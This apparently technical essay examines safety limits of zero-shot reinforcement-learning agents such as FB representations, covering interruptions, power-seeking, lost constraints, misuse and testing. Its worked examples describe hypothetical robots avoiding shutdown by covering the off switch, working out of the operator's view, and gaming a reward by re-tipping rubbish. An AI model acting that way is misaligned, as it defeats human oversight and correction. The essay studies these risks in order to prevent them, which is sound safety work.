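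Much of the case for reward-free pretraining also holds despite the success of language models. That success depends on an enormous record of people describing and doing things in words, which has no equivalent for robot movement. Rubric training also needs criteria for every task and a judge for every attempt, whereas an FB agent needs only transitions. The long-document agent made eight attempts at each task and was trained on 64 high-end GPUs.

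Language-model agents also often reason before they act, which the definition of zero-shot reinforcement learning rules out. The long-document agent could write up to 65,536 tokens (words or parts of words) per response. Taking the time to write that much is reasonable for a report, but a robot that has been pushed must choose its next movement within a fraction of a second.

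## What this means for controlling learned agents

An agent that starts moving as soon as it receives a reward function leaves its user little time to notice a mistake. The "controllable" agents that Touati and colleagues describe are useful but not necessarily safe. The person in charge of a robot also needs to be able to stop it, and to know that it has interpreted an instruction as intended. Other people may be able to instruct it too, and some may want to use it to do harm.

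### Changing the instruction

Suppose a user changes their mind halfway through a task. An agent that had learned to protect its current task might try to prevent this, but the training equations suggest that a zero-shot agent has no reason to. For the invented reward B(s)·z, each update moves the value of an action towards

B(s₁)·z + γ F̄(s₁, π_z(s₁), z)·z

The reward, the predicted future value and the policy that picks the next action all use the same task vector z. Training moves the prediction for s₁ towards a target that also uses z, and the same holds for each later state, so the agent values every action as if its current task would last forever. Nothing in the equation represents a user who replaces z. The same is true of universal successor features. The equation comes from Touati and colleagues, but the conclusion about new instructions is inferred from it and assumes that training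 succeeds.

For example, suppose a robot can earn a reward of 1 per step at a bench in view of its operator, or 0.95 per step at a bench out of view. At the first bench, there is a 10% chance after each step that the operator gives it a new task, after which the old task earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, an agent that accounted for this chance would value the first bench at 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 5.3 and the second at 9.5, so it would work out of view. The zero-shot agent ignores this chance, so it values the benches at 10 and 9.5 and goes to the first.

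The agent is indifferent to the operator rather than cooperative. If the shortest route crosses the cable of the operator's transmitter, and the reward doesn't depend on the cable, the agent will drive over it.

The argument also fails if the instruction is part of the environment that the agent models. Suppose the operator at the first bench switches the robot off instead of giving it a new task, and the data record this as a transition to an "off" state that has no reward and that the robot can't leave. F and B then predict visits to "off" as they do for any other state. The agent's own values become 5.3 and 9.5, and it avoids the operator. If the data also show that covering the switch prevents a shutdown, the agent has a reason to cover it. The user could reward the "off" state, but if the reward were too large, the agent would try to get itself switched off.

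### Interruptions in the training data

Orseau and Armstrong studied a similar problem in 2016, in agents that keep learning while people interrupt them. In their abstract, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reproduced in *new paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), they warn that an agent that expects rewards may learn to avoid interruptions, for example by disabling a red button. An interruption here temporarily replaces the agent's choice of action. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates the definition of a safely interruptible policy as one under which the agent still learns to collect rewards optimally for a world with no further interruptions.

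Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning has this property, under conditions on exploration. Q-learning computes its updates as if the agent will take the best next action, even when an operator made it do something else. Sarsa, which learns from the action actually taken next, needs a modification to have the property.

By the same reasoning, interruptions in a replay buffer shouldn't bias FB, because its updates use π_z(s₁) instead of the recorded next action. One-step FB uses the recorded action, as Sarsa does, so if operators often stopped the robot at a certain doorway, one-step FB would predict that the robot stops there and would undervalue tasks on the other side. These are inferences from the update rules, and the original proofs do not cover neural networks that approximate a whole family of policies.

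What the agent learns from an interruption also depends on how the data record it. Suppose the robot sends the command "forward" while the operator's override holds the motors still. If the log records the action as "stop", the agent learns what stopping does, but if it records "forward", the agent learns that moving forward fails near the operator. Even an agent trained with Q-learning would then learn to go around the operator, because it would treat the override as part of the environment.

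### Keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general reason to expect agents to resist being switched off. Its theorem covers finite environments with certain symmetries. Roughly, if the options left open by one action include a copy of those left open by another, plus others, then the first action is optimal for most reward functions.

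Suppose a robot can stay forever in any of three rooms or in the "off" state, and that γ is close to 1. If the four states have independent random rewards from the same distribution, "off" has the highest reward only a quarter of the time, so the optimal policy avoids it for three-quarters of reward functions.

The theorem applies only partly to zero-shot agents. If training succeeds, every FB policy is optimal for some reward, as the theorem requires. But the theorem compares each reward function with versions that swap rewards between states, and the agent can usually represent only some of those versions, depending on its features. With a single feature that is 1 for "off" and 0 for the rooms, "off" has the highest reward for half of all task vectors. With one feature for each room and none for "off", it has the highest reward only if all three weights are negative, which happens for one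 in eight random task vectors. The robot therefore avoids being switched off in 50% of tasks in the first case and 87.5% in the second, instead of 75%. This calculation is not in the literature cited here, but it suggests that designers should check the tendency for their own features rather than rely on the theorem.

The agent keeps options open only when that helps it maximize reward for its current task. The policies that Ollivier calls "sharp" give no weight to what the user might want next. In the earlier three-state environment, an agent that has gone to state 2 can't obey a later instruction to stay in state 0. Similarly, a new instruction can stop a robot from breaking more vases but can't repair the broken ones. The discount factor makes this worse. With γ = 0.98 and 50 steps per second, a consequence six seconds (300 steps) away counts for about 0.2% as much as an immediate one.

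Users can penalize irreversible damage in the reward, but only if they think of it beforehand and the agent's features can represent it.

### When a constraint disappears

To forbid an area, a user subtracts a penalty from the task vector, just as for a single hazard:

z = z_task − λ z_c, where z_c = E[ c(s) B(s) ]

Here c(s) is 1 in the forbidden area and 0 elsewhere, and λ is the size of the penalty. Touati and Ollivier give a version of this formula for a single goal and a list of forbidden states. They add that λ must also correct for the frequency of those states in the training data, and that this frequency isn't available to the agent.

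If c is uncorrelated with B, then z_c is zero, and even a huge penalty has no effect on the agent's behavior. The agent still carries out the rest of the instruction competently, so the user has no reason to suspect a problem.

Total loss is probably rare, but partial loss may be common, because FB blurs local details and many constraints are local, such as the edge of a staircase. In the earlier ring of 100 states, the 21 feature dimensions that best describe long-run movement capture 98% of the constraint, measured by its squared size, when half of the ring is forbidden, but only 21% when a single state is forbidden. A penalty of 1 at that state becomes a fitted penalty of 0.21, while the states on either side, which should have none, get 0.195 each, so the agent is penalized only slightly more for standing on the hazard than for standing next to it.

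This resembles goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022 by training an agent on levels of the video game CoinRun where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, often ignoring the coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues stressed the same year that this can happen even when the designers specify the reward correctly.

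A zero-shot agent can fail in a similar way even in familiar situations, because compression alone can replace the user's reward with a different one. But the user can check this substitute reward before the agent moves by computing B(s)·z for any state, whereas the CoinRun agent's goal was not stored in a form a user could read.

### How far the fitting error can warn the user

The residual, the difference between the requested and fitted rewards, would reveal many lost constraints, but a system that reports only the average residual could easily miss them. Suppose the user labels 10,000 states, one of which is a hazard with a reward of −1. If the fit gives the hazard a reward of 0 and is perfect everywhere else, the average squared error is only 0.0001. But with γ = 0.98, an agent that stays on the hazard loses 50 in total discounted reward. Tu and colleagues' bound on the lost value accordingly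 uses the largest error in any state. A system should therefore show users the states with the largest errors.

It could also fit the constraint separately from the task. If B is normalised, the share of the constraint that the fit retains is ‖z_c‖² / E[c²], which gives the 98% and 21% above. This takes one extra average per constraint, and the user could see from a low share which part of the instruction had been lost.

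Neither check would detect the CoinRun failure. If every coin in the data lies beside the end wall, the features may represent the coin and the wall as one thing. A reward for the coin then fits with no residual, but the agent goes to the wall when someone moves the coin. To discover this, a user would have to construct a state with the coin somewhere else and check its fitted reward. The residual also does not measure errors in F or in the policy network, so the agent may perform a task badly even when its reward fits well.

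### Bad instructions

Sometimes an agent interprets an instruction correctly, but the instruction itself is flawed. A careless user might reward a cleaning robot for each piece of rubbish it picks up, which also rewards it for tipping out the bin and picking the rubbish up again. The designer of an ordinary agent could notice this during training, but the user of a zero-shot agent may not notice until the agent does it. The user can then correct the reward in seconds instead of retraining the agent.

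The same speed helps someone who wants to cause harm. They can try hundreds of reward functions in a day without the skill or computing power needed to train an agent, whereas they could use a single-task agent only for the task it was trained on.

Robots that take instructions in words can at least be told to refuse. *Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026) tests this by adding a request to reject hazardous instructions and put safety before the task. The request reduced unsafe behaviour only partly, and often led to too many refusals or worse performance on the task. An FB agent has no comparable way to judge a request. For example, it can't tell from a reward for standing at certain coordinates that somebody is sleeping there.

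A designer could limit which task vectors the agent accepts. The simplest filter would reject any z that gives a forbidden state a high fitted reward. That filter would miss harm done on the way to a harmless goal, so a better one would use F·B to predict how often the policy will visit forbidden states. But it can't distinguish a hazard from its surroundings if B represents them the same way. Banning particular components of z wouldn't work, because they have no fixed meaning.

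Another option is to limit what the agent learns. FB-CPR keeps a humanoid's movements close to recordings of people, and Li and colleagues built their physical robot's controller on it. This rules out some strange and possibly dangerous movements, but it doesn't limit the goals the robot moves towards. It can also allow punches and kicks, since people make them, and the recorded movements that the robot reproduced included fighting.

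*Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) steers agents away from specific behaviours while they train without task rewards. A foundation model receives a written requirement and a description of the state, then writes a function that returns 1 when the state meets the requirement and a different value when it doesn't. The algorithm uses this score to reweight the rewards for discovering skills. The simulated HalfCheetah learned not to flip over, which it did often under the unmodified method, and a four-legged body learned to stay out of the southern half of a plane. These agents discover skills but don't accept arbitrary rewards. If the method were adapted to FB, a user could still send a task vector for flipping, and nobody would know what an agent that had never practised flipping would do.

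*Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* (2026) also raises the question of why designers leave safety out of the stage at which a robot forms its internal representation. It reports that most current work covers collisions, joint limits and grasp force, and adds broader safe behaviour afterwards. It suggests generating dangerous situations artificially so that robots can learn about them without putting anyone at risk.

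### Constraints with a budget

A penalty in the reward puts a price on a hazard, whereas safety rules often set a limit, such as at most five steps per episode in a certain area. To enforce a limit with a penalty, one has to find the right price. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, do this with successor features. Their agent, SafeDSR, keeps one list of weights for the reward and another for the cost. The same successor features then yield both the expected reward Q and the expected cost K of an action, and the agent picks the action with the highest

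Q(s, a) − λ K(s, a)

After every episode, λ rises if the cost exceeded the budget and falls if it didn't. When the forbidden area changes, the agent can relearn just the cost weights and keep its predictions of where it will go.

Girstl and colleagues tested SafeDSR in small simulated rooms, with a limit of five steps in costly cells. It reached the goal within the limit in over 60% of recent episodes with two rooms and over 30% with three, and none of the other methods did so consistently. But with one room, the best of the other methods exceeded 80%, while SafeDSR settled at about 70%. The researchers also tuned SafeDSR and left most of the other methods at their default settings, which favours SafeDSR in the comparison.

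In a further test, they trained the agent to avoid a diamond-shaped area and then changed the area to a large square. The agent adapted its route quickly by relearning only the reward and cost weights. Pretraining the features on random observations generally helped, since an agent that has always avoided an area may have no useful features for it. SafeDSR is not a zero-shot agent, though. It learns one policy for one reward, and it has to exceed the budget before λ rises.

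A zero-shot agent could try many values of λ without acting, by predicting the cost of each resulting policy, but there may be no suitable value. For example, Bagatella and colleagues compared FB with soft FB on a task where the agent had to spend as much time as possible in a target area, but less than 90% of the total. In their environment, an ordinary FB policy is either always in the area or never in it, whereas a soft FB policy can choose at random between places.

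That advantage did not clearly carry over to simulated robots, whose task was to move fast in one direction while sometimes moving in the opposite one. Soft FB with a separate generative model of future visits scored 0.17 on Walker, 0.23 on Cheetah and 0.07 on Quadruped. Policies picked at random from an ordinary FB agent scored 0.13, 0.11 and 0.03, and the confidence intervals overlapped on all three robots. The difference was clear only in the maze (0.57 against −0.01), where ordinary FB with the same generative model did about as well (0.53). Bagatella and colleagues caution that these environments weren't designed for such objectives.

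Another approach is to give the agent its budgets as inputs. *CORMA* (2026) tested such agents on combinations of budgets not used in training. The method with the highest average reward, 85.2, fed all the budgets into a transformer. It broke the safety limit on all nine tasks, and its worst constraint averaged 1.85 times its limit. *CORMA*'s own method stayed just inside the limits, with worst-case ratios of 0.94 to 0.98, on three tasks where a close competitor exceeded them. An agent can therefore receive a new limit as an input and still exceed it, and its reward score will not show this.

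An agent that meets its cost budget on average can still be dangerous. For example, it would meet a budget of five if 95 episodes had no cost and five had a cost of 100 each. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that limits on expected cost cannot certify that individual actions are safe. Shields, which block unsafe actions as the agent runs, can offer guarantees, but only if their model of the dynamics is valid and they operate continuously.

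*A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (2024) addresses the problem with averages by extending the successor measure so that, for a new reward function, one can compute the whole distribution of a policy's returns without further learning. A user could then distinguish a policy that enters a hazard for one step in every run from one that stays there for 100 steps in one run out of 100. The ordinary successor measure gives both the same value, apart from discounting. Knowing the distribution shows how risky a policy is but does not by itself produce a cautious one. Choosing among an agent's existing policies helps only if one of them is cautious.

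### Testing a whole family of policies

An ordinary agent has one policy to test before use, while a zero-shot agent has a continuous family of them. One can start by testing random task vectors. If 1,024 of them cause no accident, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of random vectors would. This bound may not hold for the tasks users choose, which aren't random. With 50 dimensions, the chance that a random vector lies within 25 degrees of a given one is less than one in 10¹⁵, so the test will almost certainly have included nothing close to a particular user's task. Even a vector that lies between safe ones may be unsafe, because a small change in z can switch the agent to a very different policy.

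FB allows a more targeted test for a known hazard h. The tester can set z = B(h), which instructs the agent to spend as much time at h as it can. If the representation is exact, the main theorem implies that no other policy visits h more from the same starting state. In a deterministic simulator, one run per hazard and starting state would then show how much any instruction could make the agent visit that hazard. A trained representation is approximate, so the tester should also search for other vectors that lead to h more often. This test is a proposal based on the theorem, and it covers only hazards that someone has thought of and the state describes.

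The system can also predict which states its policy will visit before it runs an instruction. Bagatella and colleagues ranked policies using these predictions, then ranked them again by running them in the study's simplest environment. They compared the two rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Objective | FB, using F·B | FB, generative model | Soft FB, using F·B | Soft FB, generative model |
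|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Exploration | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Constraint | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.96 |

F·B ranked policies well by ordinary reward but hardly at all by the constrained objective, so good reward predictions are not evidence that the same network can check a safety limit. The separate generative model was much more reliable but needed extra training, and the test environment involved only a single decision. Bagatella and colleagues note that such generative models are less accurate for bodies like Quadruped.

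The predictions also depend on the dynamics staying the same. A robot carrying a heavy load may slide into an area that its policy avoided in every test. Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, add a second list of weights, which describes the dynamics as the task vector describes the reward. On a grid with new combinations of rewards and dynamics, their agent's policy accuracy was 93.6%, against 86.7% for universal successor features. The method requires the new dynamics to be known and, like the reward, to be a weighted sum of features.

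Since no set of tests can cover every instruction and load, a deployed robot needs safeguards that work while it runs. *Physical AI* reaches the same conclusion for constrained policies, which may still propose unsafe actions. *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* recommends that a robot detect unfamiliar situations and then stop or let a person take over by remote control. If the designers later train on such episodes, they should record the person's commands as the actions. Otherwise, the next agent may learn to treat people as obstacles to avoid.
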